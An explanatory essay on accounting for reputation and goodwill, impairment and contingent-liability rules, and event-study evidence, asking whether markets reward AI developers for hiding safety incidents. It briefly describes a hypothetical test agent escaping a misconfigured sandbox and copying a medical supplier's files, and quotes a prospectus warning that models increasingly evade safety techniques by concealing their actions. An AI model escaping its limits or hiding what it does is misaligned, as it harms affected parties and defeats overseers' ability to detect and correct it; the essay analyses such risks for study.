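# Reputation, Goodwill and Whether Markets Reward AI Developers for Under-Reporting Safety Incidents

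## What are reputation and goodwill in a company's accounts?

A company's reputation is what customers, investors, staff and governments expect of it, to the extent that those expectations affect its future income. For the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some of those expectations concern safety. Customers want systems that stay within their limits, and governments want to be told when a system doesn't. The developer is often the first to learn of a failure, and sometimes the only one. Does a valuable reputation make a developer more likely to hide such incidents or to report them?

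The better a company's reputation, the more it has to lose when bad news comes out, which is a reason to keep quiet about a safety incident. But outsiders may find out anyway, and a company that hid the incident then loses its reputation for honesty as well as safety. Which reason is stronger depends on how much the reputation is worth, who notices when it declines, and how likely the incident is to stay secret.

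Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described how lost reputation becomes lost income. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reviews the risks listed in the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. One is a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute is not a safety incident, but an incident that frightened customers would presumably cost the company money in the same way.

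Reputation has a money value, but for most AI developers the "goodwill" figure in the company's accounts is the wrong place to look for it.

### Three meanings of goodwill

In ordinary speech, a company has goodwill when the public likes and trusts it. This goodwill matters commercially, but it has no price of its own.

In accounting, goodwill is the part of the price paid for a business that exceeds the fair value of its identifiable net assets. Fair value is roughly what an asset would fetch in an orderly sale, and net assets are assets minus debts. Goodwill in this sense arises only when someone buys a business.

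Investors and journalists also use "goodwill" more loosely, for the excess of a company's market value over its book value. Market value is what investors would pay for the whole company, based on its share price or a private funding round. Book value is the company's assets minus its liabilities, as shown in its accounts. The excess can be very large, and people sometimes read it as the value of the company's name.

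Anthropic shows why the gap between a company's market value and its book value shouldn't be treated as a measure of reputation. Its IPO price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A few weeks earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), his post on the prospectus, that the company had raised $141 billion over its life and still had $131 billion in cash. Cash is not the same as book value, because Anthropic also has equipment, contracts and obligations. But the cash is less than a tenth of the market value, and it would be absurd to call the rest reputation.

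Most of the gap between market and book value reflects expected growth. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran worked backwards from the prices of Anthropic and OpenAI to the revenues that would justify them. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, also repeated an earlier argument that investors would price both companies on measures such as annualised run rates, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. If investors doubled their forecast of the world's demand for AI tomorrow, the gap would widen by hundreds of billions of dollars without anyone trusting Anthropic more. The gap also includes reputation, the skills of the staff, software that the company wrote itself, and research that has not yet become a product. Because reputation is mixed with everything else, researchers who want to put a price on it measure how much market value moves when bad news arrives.

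Accounting standard-setters take the same view of the gap. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the rules that companies in most large economies outside the United States follow. Under its standard on assets without physical substance, *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), many factors may explain a difference between a company's fair value and its identifiable net assets, but the difference does not represent the cost of any intangible asset the company controls.

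### Why accounts leave out a reputation that the company built

An intangible asset must pass several tests before it can appear in a company's accounts under the accounting standard IAS 38. It must be identifiable, which means either that the company could separate it from the rest of the business and sell, license or rent it out, or that it arises from a contract or another legal right. The company must control the asset, which means being able to obtain its benefits and keep others from them. Future benefits must be probable, and the company must be able to measure the asset's cost reliably.

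A reputation for safety does poorly against nearly all of these criteria. An AI developer cannot sell its customers' trust to a rival and carry on trading without it, nor can it enforce that trust in court. The IASB states that a company usually has too little control over its customers' loyalty, or over the future work of a skilled team, for either to count as an intangible asset.

The cost of building a reputation is also hard to separate from other spending. Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year on its safety staff. Some of that money buys research, some improves the product, and some earns the company a good name, but nobody could say how much went to each. IAS 38 bars companies from recording brands and customer lists that they created themselves, because spending on them can't be distinguished from the cost of developing the business as a whole. This applies even to a brand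 name with a trademark, a legal right that could allow it to pass the test of identifiability. Companies also can't record internally generated goodwill, the general value that a company has built up in itself.

The ban keeps trust out of a company's accounts, but it does not cover everything the company makes. Research counts as an expense in the year the company spends the money, while later development work, including work on software, can become an asset if the company can show, among other things, that the product is technically feasible and how it will earn money.

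American rules, which apply to Anthropic, are much the same. They come from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), and the accounting firm EY reproduces them in its guide *Intangibles — goodwill and other* (2026). Under ASC 350, a company must treat as an expense the costs of "developing, maintaining, or restoring" intangible assets, including goodwill, that are not specifically identifiable or that belong to the business as a whole. Some self-developed software is again an exception. "Restoring" includes winning back public trust after an accident. If a company spends $50 million on such a campaign, the full amount reduces its profit for the year and creates no asset, however well the campaign works.

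### What changes when somebody buys the company

A purchase provides a price agreed between buyer and seller, and both sets of rules rely on that price as evidence. In a takeover, the IASB treats the tests of probable benefit and reliable measurement as always satisfied for an identifiable intangible asset, reasoning that the fair value already reflects the buyer's expectations. This applies whether or not the acquired company had ever recorded the asset. The American rule for takeovers, ASC 805, also requires the buyer to record identifiable intangible assets separately from goodwill, as Deloitte's *4.10 Intangible Assets* explains, and it uses the same two routes to identifiability. A customer list missing from its maker's accounts can therefore become an asset in the buyer's. However, according to IFRS Community's *Accounting for Business Combinations (IFRS 3)*, the list fails the separability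 test if confidentiality terms or the law prohibit its sale. This restriction could matter to a company that holds sensitive conversations.

Goodwill is what remains after the buyer has valued everything identifiable. Uniqus' *ASC Insight Series* gives the American formula as what the buyer paid, plus the value of any stake that other owners keep and any stake the buyer already held, minus the net identifiable assets. If the buyer had no earlier stake and buys the whole company, goodwill is the price minus the net identifiable assets.

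If a buyer pays $10 billion for the whole of an AI company with identifiable net assets of $4 billion, it records $6 billion of goodwill. Suppose an identical company, with the same products, staff, customers and public standing, has never been bought. For simplicity, suppose also that its equipment is worth what its accounts show and that it has charged all its spending on technology as an expense. The division of the $4 billion below is only an illustration.

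| | Bought company, in the buyer's accounts | Identical company, never sold |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, computers and other equipment | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Brand, customer contracts and technology | $2 billion | $0 |
| Debts | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |
| Identifiable net assets | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Goodwill | $6 billion | $0 |
| Total | $10 billion | $2 billion |

The two companies are worth the same to an investor, but one adds $10 billion to a balance sheet and the other shows $2 billion, only because the first was acquired.

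Neither column has a line for reputation, and the $6 billion of goodwill does not measure it. According to the IASB, goodwill may come from synergy, the extra value assets have in combination, or from things that do not qualify as assets individually, such as a skilled workforce. The buyer may also have paid too much. Some of the bought company's reputation is recorded outside goodwill, in the $2 billion for its brand and customer contracts. If an incident drove customers away from both companies, the buyer might have to record a write-down. The company that was never sold would have no goodwill to write down, but its owners would lose just as much.

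A deal produces goodwill only if the buyer acquires a functioning business. A developer that buys just a collection of computers and patents must spread the price across the individual assets, and it records no goodwill under either the IASB's *International Financial Reporting Standard 3 Business Combinations* or the American rule. The rules treat specially trained employees oddly. In the American text that EY reproduces, employees who come with a group of purchased assets can count as an intangible asset. The same people are not an asset for the employer who trained them, and in a full takeover their value becomes part of goodwill.

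In December 2024 the FASB asked the public whether it should rewrite its rules on accounting for intangible assets. Bloomberg Government's *Input Sought to Rewrite Intangibles Accounting Rules for AI Era* (2024) reported that new rules could narrow the gap between book and market values. The board also asked whether the treatment of an intangible asset should depend on how the company obtained it, according to Deloitte's *FASB Requests Feedback Related to Intangible Assets* (2024). IMA (2025), the association of management accountants, supported a project on intangibles, in phases. A committee of corporate finance executives opposed a broad project and, in Financial Executives International's *CCR Responds to the FASB's Invitation to Comment*, specifically rejected treating bought and self-developed intangibles alike. The international board is also still working on the subject, and ISCA's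 *international news* (2026) lists intangible assets and goodwill among the topics for a meeting in November 2026.

Accounting reform might well bring more patents, software and data into the accounts. It seems much less likely to bring in trust, which would still be inseparable from the company and whose cost would still be impossible to measure. For the foreseeable future, damage to a reputation that an AI developer built itself will show up mainly in market value, customers and legal liability, and hardly at all on the balance sheet.

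### What counts as an incident, and whom a company can tell

A safety incident here means an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its intended limits, or nearly did. For example, a developer might be testing an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, on a network that should have no connection to the outside. If someone has misconfigured the network, the agent could reach a medical supplier's server and copy some files before engineers stop it an hour later. That would be an incident even if the files were worthless. It would also be an incident if a firewall blocked the agent at the last step, although only the developer would then know about it.

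Under-reporting means failing to disclose an incident the company knows of, disclosing it late or describing it too mildly, whether or not the law requires a report. The developer might never mention the supplier's server, wait to disclose the incident until it has finished selling shares, or publish a true but nearly uninformative note about "unexpected network activity" during a test. It would be harsh to count a few days' silence as under-reporting when it protects the people at risk while engineers close the hole, but silence that continues long after the repair should count.

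The definition covers only incidents a company knows about, so a company that monitors its systems badly will report few incidents without under-reporting any. A short list of incidents can therefore mean that a company is safe, that it is secretive or that it fails to detect incidents. That failure is not always a choice. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing what they are doing, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

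Whether a company must tell investors about an incident depends largely on whether the incident is material. In American securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court set out this test for shareholder votes in *TSC Industries v. Northway* in 1976 and extended it to the buying and selling of shares in *Basic v. Levinson* in 1988. For uncertain events, the Court in *Basic* weighed the event's probability against its size. It also held that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak, so a company does not always have to announce a material fact immediately.

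Materiality depends on how much an incident matters to investors, so serious harm to others can look small. If the developer settled the medical supplier incident for $50 million, that would be about 0.003 percent of a $1.5 trillion market value, though the incident might bankrupt the supplier. An incident that costs the developer little can still be material if it changes what investors believe about the product, for instance by showing that the company cannot contain its own agents.

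Investors are only one of four audiences, and telling one of them does not amount to telling the others:

- The public learns from a blog post, a technical report or the press.
- Investors learn from securities filings or, while a company is still private, from what it tells them in a funding round.
- A regulator may receive a confidential report that nobody else reads.
- Affected parties, here the medical supplier and the people whose records were in the files, need a direct warning and enough detail to protect themselves.

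The company risks different losses depending on whom it tells. A confidential report to a regulator does not affect its public reputation unless the report leaks. A warning to the supplier may bring a lawsuit. A public account reaches everyone at once, including rivals' salespeople.

The affected parties have the least commercial influence over the company, since they may be neither its customers nor its shareholders. Some developers have a legal form that requires directors to consider such people's interests. Anthropic describes itself on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those materially affected by its conduct and against a stated public purpose. The directors must therefore weigh the supplier's interests, but this duty does not by itself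 require them to tell the supplier about an incident.

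## Does a safety incident reduce the assets an AI developer reports?

After a safety incident, a developer must pay for lawyers and weeks of engineering repairs, which immediately reduces its profit and cash whether or not the public hears of the incident. If accounting gives developers a reason to stay quiet, it must be through two further charges that they could hope to avoid by doing so: a write-down of goodwill and a liability for legal claims.

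### How a company tests its goodwill

A listed American company keeps purchased goodwill in its accounts at the original amount until a test shows that the business is worth less than its recorded value. The resulting write-down is called an impairment. The company tests each "reporting unit" separately. According to Accounting Today's *FASB adds project on goodwill impairment* (2026), a reporting unit is an operating segment (a part of the business whose results senior management reviews on its own) or a part one level below that.

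The American standard, ASC 350, requires a company to test goodwill for impairment every year. The company must also run a test between the annual ones if an event makes it more likely than not that a reporting unit's fair value has fallen below its carrying amount, which is the value of its net assets, including goodwill, in the accounts. The standard's examples of such events include litigation, changes in customers, falling revenue and a sustained fall in the share price. A safety incident will usually trigger a test only through consequences like these. If nobody outside the company knows about the incident, those consequences may not arrive for years, leaving only the annual test to detect any loss of value.

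Because the fall in share price must be "sustained", a drop that lasts one afternoon after an incident would not by itself require a company to test goodwill. This matters for AI companies, whose shares can swing widely within hours. Shares in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rose 9.4 percent during one trading day in August 2026 and then dropped more than 8 percent after hours, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026).

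The company then estimates the unit's fair value and compares it with the carrying amount, unless a review of the circumstances has already shown that a shortfall is unlikely. If fair value is lower, the company writes off the difference, up to the amount of goodwill in the unit:

write-down = the smaller of (carrying amount − fair value) and the unit's goodwill

The company can't reverse the write-down later, even if every customer comes back.

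Suppose the AI company from the earlier example, which was bought for $10 billion, including $6 billion of goodwill, is now worth $14 billion but still has a carrying amount of $10 billion. The table shows the write-downs after three incidents of increasing severity, under the American rules and under the international standard, IAS 36. The last column is for an identical company that was never acquired.

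| Fair value after the incident | Value lost | Write-down, US rules | Write-down, IAS 36 | Write-down, company never sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | $3 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $9 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $3 billion | $11 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion of goodwill, up to $1 billion of other assets | $0 |

The first $4 billion of lost value does not appear in the accounts. It is growth since the purchase, which the buyer could not record as goodwill because it built that growth itself. Even a purchased business can therefore lose self-built reputation without an accounting entry, and the better the business has done since the purchase, the more it can lose this way.

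IAS 36 differs from the American test in a few ways. The unit is a "cash-generating unit", the smallest group of assets that brings in cash largely independently of others, or a group of such units. The company compares the unit's carrying amount with the higher of what it could sell the unit for, after selling costs, and the present value of the cash it expects from continuing to run it. If an incident lowers what buyers would pay but management still forecasts healthy sales, the second figure may prevent a write-down (the table assumes that the two are equal). A shortfall larger than the goodwill also reduces the recorded value of the unit's other assets. American companies test those assets separately, and before the goodwill, so an incident that drove customers away might first reduce the recorded value of the customer contracts.

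American accounting rules don't allow a buyer to avoid the $1 billion charge by hiding the incident. They define fair value by reference to buyers and sellers who know what the customary checks before a purchase would bring out. Those checks might well reveal a serious incident in the company's own records, so the company should allow for it in the estimate. In practice, hiding the incident can delay a write-down, at least until customers find out, because a reporting unit has no share price of its own, management supplies the forecasts, and an auditor who hasn't heard of the incident can't ask why the forecasts don't account for it.

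Delaying the write-down may not be worth much. A write-down uses no cash, and many investors told FASB staff that they generally leave the amounts out of their financial models. Some respondents summarised in FASB's *Goodwill* (2026), a set of slides for a meeting with the international board, said lenders ignore goodwill because they can't easily turn it into money. Managers may still fear bad headlines or have bonuses tied to reported profit, which gives a few executives a personal reason to keep quiet. But this would outweigh the incident's effect on sales only at an unusual company.

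### Plans to test less often

Goodwill write-downs are small relative to total goodwill. CFO Brew's *Goodwill might not be the problem after all* (2026) reported one estimate that American public companies carry about $5.6 trillion of goodwill, and a count by the valuation firm Kroll of $96 billion in write-downs in 2024. Those write-downs equal under 2 percent of the goodwill, though the two figures come from different firms and may not cover the same companies.

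The share could fall further. In July 2026 the FASB decided to make targeted improvements to how often companies test goodwill and at what level, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds July 29 Meeting* (2026). Its staff recommended dropping the annual test, so that companies would test only after a triggering event, and moving the test up to the operating segment. The staff conceded that testing larger units could lead to fewer write-downs, but thought the savings in cost and complexity justified the change.

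Larger units produce fewer write-downs because one business's surplus of fair value over carrying amount can offset another's shortfall. Suppose the purchased AI company shares a segment with a business that the buyer developed itself, which is worth $30 billion but has a carrying amount of $5 billion. After the incident reduces the purchased company's value to $9 billion, a test of that company alone gives a charge of $1 billion. A test of the whole segment gives no charge, because the segment's fair value of $39 billion exceeds its carrying amount of $15 billion.

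Dropping the annual test would matter more for concealment. Today a company has to assess the unit's value each year even if management has noticed no trigger. Under the staff's plan, a company that treated an incident as too minor to count as a trigger might not test for years. The board's vice chair, Hillary Salo, supported removing the annual test because of its cost, but CFO Dive reported that she was concerned that relying on triggering events could be complicated. The project is at an early stage, and the chair proposed that the staff next gather more information on costs.

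The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) has proposed a different remedy: requiring buyers to tell investors how their acquisitions have performed. Its proposals, published in March 2024, also include changes to the IAS 36 test. The project's web page, *Goodwill and Impairment*, shows that the board was still discussing in September 2026 what information about later performance to require. In May, only seven of its 13 members agreed that the benefits of the suggested disclosures would justify their costs. A buyer that had to report against its original targets would find it harder to hide a slump in a purchased AI business behind the rest of the group, although it could still withhold the cause.

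### How much goodwill AI developers carry

A write-down is a serious threat only to a developer with a lot of goodwill in a unit whose value depends on the safety of its AI. Large technology groups have a lot of goodwill, but much of it is assigned to their other businesses.

| Company | Date of accounts | Goodwill | Market value at that date | Goodwill as a share of market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
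| Microsoft | June 2025 | $119.5 billion | about $3.7 trillion | 3.2% |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | December 2024 | $31.9 billion | about $2.3 trillion | 1.4% |
| Meta | December 2024 | $20.7 billion | about $1.5 trillion | 1.4% |

Microsoft also reported $22.6 billion of other intangible assets. Later purchases will have changed these totals, and Alphabet's accounts in the table predate its agreement in March 2025 to pay $32 billion for the security company Wiz. But the proportions could be well off without changing the conclusion. If Meta had written off all its goodwill, the charge would have equalled 1.4 percent of its market value, and its share price can move that much in an ordinary day's trading. Much of Microsoft's goodwill came from buying the games publisher Activision Blizzard and the professional network LinkedIn, and a failure of one of Microsoft's AI agents would not obviously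 make either worth less.

The table omits Anthropic and SpaceX because no goodwill total turned up for either. Anthropic's goodwill is probably small. By Mowshowitz's figures, the company still holds most of the money it has raised, which suggests it has not spent heavily on acquisitions, though it could have paid for them in shares. Even $10 billion of goodwill would be less than 1 percent of its $1.5 trillion market value.

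SpaceX created no new goodwill when it took over xAI, which makes the Grok models, and the social network X. Elon Musk already controlled all three companies, and American rules don't treat a transfer between companies under common control as a purchase, so SpaceX carried over the old book values. *The Common Control Troika*, a blog post by Development Corporate, correctly says that this avoided a fresh valuation. It also argues that the treatment spared SpaceX a massive write-down on the $44 billion that Musk's group had paid for X. That seems wrong, because if SpaceX had bought X from an outsider, it would have recorded X's assets at their current value, with new goodwill for whatever it paid above that, and would have had no old price to write down.

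However, SpaceX may soon have a lot of purchased goodwill. The investor Tunguz reports in *SpaceXAI spent $18b of capex last quarter, $16b of it on AI* that SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, subject to regulators' approval. If the deal closes, most of the price could well become goodwill. If Grok and Cursor then each caused an incident that destroyed $20 billion of value, the Cursor incident could lead to a large write-down, but the Grok incident probably wouldn't. Even for Cursor, the result would depend on whether SpaceX tested it for impairment alone or together with xAI.

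### Claims that nobody has made yet

A legal claim reduces a company's net assets in a different way. The company records a liability and an expense when it expects to lose, and its cash falls later, when it pays. This applies whether or not the developer has been acquired, because it does not depend on a purchase.

In the United States, ASC 450 covers loss contingencies, which are possible losses that depend on a future event such as a court judgment. A company must accrue a loss, meaning record it before paying, if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate its size. "Probable" here means likely, and accountants commonly read it as a chance of 70 percent or more. If a loss is probable but the company can't estimate it, or if it is only reasonably possible, meaning more than remote but less than likely, the company must describe it in a note to the accounts instead of accruing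 it. Companies mostly don't need to mention remote losses.

The international standard, IAS 37, is similar but has a lower threshold for recording a liability. A company records one when a past event has created an obligation, payment is more likely than not, and a reliable estimate is possible. It describes other obligations in a note unless payment is remote. The amounts recorded under the two standards can also differ. Suppose the developer whose agent copied a medical supplier's files expects to settle for between $30 million and $80 million, with no figure in that range more likely than any other. Under ASC 450 it accrues the minimum, $30 million, and discloses that it may lose more, while under IAS 37 it records the midpoint, $55 million.

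If the supplier hasn't noticed the theft, it falls under a special rule in ASC 450 for unasserted claims, which are claims nobody has made yet. When no potential claimant has shown awareness of a possible claim, the company need not disclose it unless someone will probably make the claim and there is a reasonable possibility that the company will lose. The rule spares companies from having to alert people to lawsuits they might never have thought of.

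A developer can satisfy that rule just by staying silent. Suppose its lawyers believe the supplier would certainly sue and win if it knew, but they put the chance of it finding out at 20 percent. The claim is then not probable, and the developer may leave it out of its accounts altogether. If the developer warns the supplier, the exception no longer applies, the loss becomes probable, and the developer has to record at least $30 million. Leaving out the claim would be harder under IAS 37, which has no separate exception for unasserted claims. A 20 percent chance of payment is hard to call remote, so the developer would have to disclose a material obligation in a note even while the supplier knew nothing. In extremely rare cases, the developer may omit details that would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute, but it must still disclose the general nature of the dispute.

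Several things narrow the American exception. ASC 450 treats claims as predictable after accidents and catastrophes, so a company can't use the exception after an incident that people will notice. The 20 percent must be an honest forecast that allows for the chance that the supplier's own security logs, a departing engineer or a regulator's inquiry will reveal the incident. And where a law requires the developer to notify people whose medical records leaked, a developer that intends to comply must assume they will find out.

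Outside checks on the forecast are weak, however. Auditors write to a company's lawyers about pending and possible claims, but for claims that nobody has made yet, they usually start from management's list of those it considers probable, so any that management thinks unlikely are left out. The lawyers are supposed to advise the company when they conclude that it must disclose something, but they can do this only if someone has told them about the incident.

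Size also limits the exception, because both sets of rules apply only to material items. A $30 million settlement would be too small to need a note in the accounts of any company in the table. The exception matters for an incident large enough to affect a very large company's accounts but still unknown to everyone it harmed. Such incidents are rare, though an agent that copied data from thousands of customers undetected might cause one.

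US accounting rules therefore do reward a developer for staying silent, but they add little to the reward it would have anyway. The developer gains mainly by not paying the supplier $30 million, and it would still have that reason to stay silent if the FASB abolished the exception. Leaving the claim out of the notes has some further value because it keeps investors from asking about it.

### Would recording reputation change the motive to hide?

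Accounting could matter more if standard-setters let companies record the reputation they built themselves as an asset, but neither board is close to doing so. When the IASB planned its intangibles project in May 2025, it left the comparison of purchased and self-built assets to a third stage, which it may never start, according to Forvis Mazars' *IASB sets objectives and direction for intangible assets project*. In July 2026 the IASB was still discussing the definition of an intangible asset, with a cloud software contract as its test case, and made no decisions. It planned to settle the project's direction in the last quarter of the year.

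The FASB has moved even less. On 13 May 2026 it considered staff research on R&D and on advertising costs, the closest its project comes to reputation. Accounts of the meeting differ, but in both the existing rules stay in place. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reports that the board voted against starting a project on R&D, while Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026) records only that the board gave the staff suggestions and made no decisions on intangibles.

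Investors aren't pressing for a change. In 22 detailed discussions, the IASB's staff asked share analysts about recording all the costs of developing intangibles as assets, then writing them down over time. The IFRS Foundation's *Exploring user information needs* (2026) reports that most of the analysts preferred better disclosure. They worried that recording more assets would rest on management's judgement, be hard to audit and make it easier to manipulate earnings. Credit analysts said an intangible asset's balance-sheet value is irrelevant to them if the company can't sell it.

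If the IASB adopted the idea anyway and extended it to spending on reputation, a developer could record its spending on safety staff as an asset. If it spent $200 million a year and wrote off each year's spending over the following five years, the asset would level off at $600 million. A bad incident might wipe out that asset, which would give the developer another reason to keep quiet. But $600 million is 0.04 percent of a $1.5 trillion market value, and investors would hardly notice the write-off beside the fall in the share price.

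Recording reputation at fair value would probably, on balance, strengthen the motive to hide incidents. If a developer recorded its reputation at $100 billion, an incident that damaged it by a tenth would produce a $10 billion loss. Because management would make the estimate, it would be much more tempted to leave the incident out than it is under today's rules. Auditors would need evidence for so large a number and might demand the company's incident records, so at least one outsider would see them. That would help if the records were complete, but the people with the most to lose from a write-down would also control what went into them.

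This risk is smaller with the disclosures that analysts asked for, which would break down a company's spending by project, product or activity and give clearer evidence of what it achieved. A developer that published its safety spending this way would create no asset that an incident could destroy. For now, analysts of technology companies often have to forecast from past performance and from what the staff paper calls management "trust" and track record. Getting caught hiding an incident would directly undermine those forecasts, though the developer's accounts might not change.

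## How much market value do companies lose when their reputation is damaged?

A company's accounts record almost nothing of its reputation, so researchers estimate the damage from its share price. If bad news lowers the share price by more than fines, damages and repairs can explain, investors presumably expect the company to earn less for other reasons, such as customers leaving or lenders charging more. Economists have measured this extra loss after false accounts, pollution, mis-sold financial products and cyberattacks. Their estimates range from no detectable loss to nearly the whole fall in the share price, and depend largely on whom the company harmed.

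### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return when news came out with the return it would probably have had otherwise. The researcher first estimates how the share normally moves with the market, often from about a year of daily returns ending just before the event. This gives an expected return for each day:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α (alpha) is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β (beta) measures how strongly the share follows the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Some studies don't estimate α and β, and subtract the market's return from the share's instead. Because news can leak early and investors may need time to digest it, researchers often add up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after. The sum is called the cumulative abnormal return.

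Suppose a listed AI company worth $200 billion announces on a Tuesday that one of its agents has corrupted clients' records. Its α is zero and its β is 1.5.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.4% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Tuesday | −1.0% | −1.5% | −4.5% | −3.0% |
| Wednesday | +0.2% | +0.3% | −0.5% | −0.8% |
| Three days | | | | −4.0% |

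The abnormal loss is 4 percent of $200 billion, or $8 billion. To find the reputational penalty, the researcher subtracts the costs that have a known price:

reputational penalty = abnormal loss − fines − damages − repair costs

If the company eventually pays $0.5 billion in fines, $1 billion to its clients and $0.5 billion for repairs, the penalty is $6 billion, or 3 percent of its market value.

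That $6 billion is inferred from the other figures, so any error in them affects it. If a rival released a cheaper model on the same Tuesday and this took $3 billion off the company's value, the true reputational penalty is only half as large. It is also half as large if investors expected the clients to win $4 billion in court, because $3 billion of the supposed reputational loss was then fear of lawsuits. The estimate is too low if rumours had already pushed the shares down the week before, because the three-day total misses that part of the damage.

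The remainder can also include losses that have little to do with trust. If the company has to withdraw the agent, it loses the profit the agent would have earned. Investors may also conclude that the technology is worse than they thought, which would lower the company's value even if every client still believed the company was acting in good faith.

A loss after a single incident could also be due to chance. If the company's shares typically move 3 percent a day for reasons unrelated to the market, a three-day total will typically vary by about 5 percent (3 × √3), so a 4 percent loss is very weak evidence that the incident did damage. Averaging over 100 independent incidents would reduce that uncertainty to about 0.5 percent, which is why the main studies pool many cases.

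### Companies that misled their investors

Companies suffer the largest reputational penalties when they publish false accounts. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 enforcement actions that US authorities began between 1978 and 2002 against companies for misrepresenting their finances. Because the average case lasted more than four years, the paper added up abnormal returns only for days with announcements, such as the first sign of trouble, an investigation, charges or a lawsuit. Shareholders lost an average of 25 percent on the day of the first sign of trouble. For the 384 companies with enough data, the average total loss was 38 percent, and their combined loss was $152.5 billion.

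Part of that fall merely removed value that had never existed. Suppose investors value a company at 1.5 times its assets, and it reports assets of $110 when it really has $100. Its shares will be worth $165 until the truth comes out and $150 afterwards, even if nobody thinks any worse of the company. To estimate this correction, Karpoff and colleagues took each company's largest annual write-off during the case and multiplied it by the typical ratio of market to book value in its industry. The total loss then divides as follows:

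| Part of the loss | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | $5.0 billion | 3.3% |
| Shareholder lawsuits | $8.6 billion | about 5.5% |
| Correction of false values | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
| Reputation (the remainder) | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |

For each dollar by which a company had misleadingly inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. Of that additional $3.08, $2.71 was due to the damage to its reputation.

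"Reputation" is a broad category here that includes more expensive credit, the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new controls. The correction is also rough, since a write-off may not capture everything that investors wrongly believed about a company's growth. But even if the true correction were twice as large, reputation would still account for 42 percent of the loss. Karpoff and colleagues think they have underestimated the reputational loss, because about half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so share prices don't reflect their later losses.

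However, the sample contains only cases that the authorities thought serious enough to pursue. The 38 percent is an estimate of what companies lose when they are caught deceiving investors, and an ordinary embarrassment should cost much less. An AI developer would most resemble these companies if it misled its shareholders about an incident that mattered to its value. The fall was about as large when the company itself disclosed an accounting irregularity as when the trouble surfaced in other ways. This suggests that investors may not reward confession, although many of these companies may have confessed only because someone was about to expose them.

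### Companies that polluted

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found nearly the opposite for pollution. Companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69 percent when the press first reported an allegation and by 1.58 percent on news of formal charges.

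In the cases with known penalties, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, and clean-up or compliance costs averaged $93.6 million. Legal penalties averaged 2.26 percent of the company's market value, but the share price fell by only 0.62 percent, so there was no remaining loss to attribute to reputation. When cases that the press first reported at settlement were excluded, about a fifth of the loss was not explained by legal penalties, but this remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Losses varied with the size of the eventual fine or damage award, not with the type of harm.

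Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original analysis and confirmed its finding. When they applied the same method to more recent violations, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average.

Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, studied environmental news about US listed companies from 1980 to 2009 and found that share prices fell significantly after reports of irresponsible behaviour. Investors may have been expecting fines, so the falls alone don't contradict the earlier result. But share prices also rose after reports of responsible behaviour, which is harder to explain by fines, unless investors took good conduct as a sign that the company would pay fewer of them in future. Investors may therefore care somewhat about a company's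 environmental record even if the average violation costs little more than its legal penalty.

### Why it matters who is harmed

False accounts and pollution differ in many ways besides the victim, so comparing them can't show why only one brings a large reputational penalty. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) provides a better test by comparing cases with different victims under the same regulators, using British cases from 2001 to early 2011. The UK's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange then normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, and announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. Shareholder lawsuits were practically unknown in Britain. Investors therefore learned nearly everything on one day and had little need to guess at future penalties.

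Of 341 cases, 83 involved listed companies. Armour and colleagues kept 40 of these, after removing cases in which news had leaked, the compensation was unclear, the company had changed owners or other news about it came out at the same time. They compared companies that had harmed customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products, with companies that had harmed outsiders, for example through weak checks against money laundering. The figures are averages, given as a percentage of market value.

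| Who was harmed | Cases | Abnormal return | Fine | Compensation | Reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0 | none |
| All | 40 | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |

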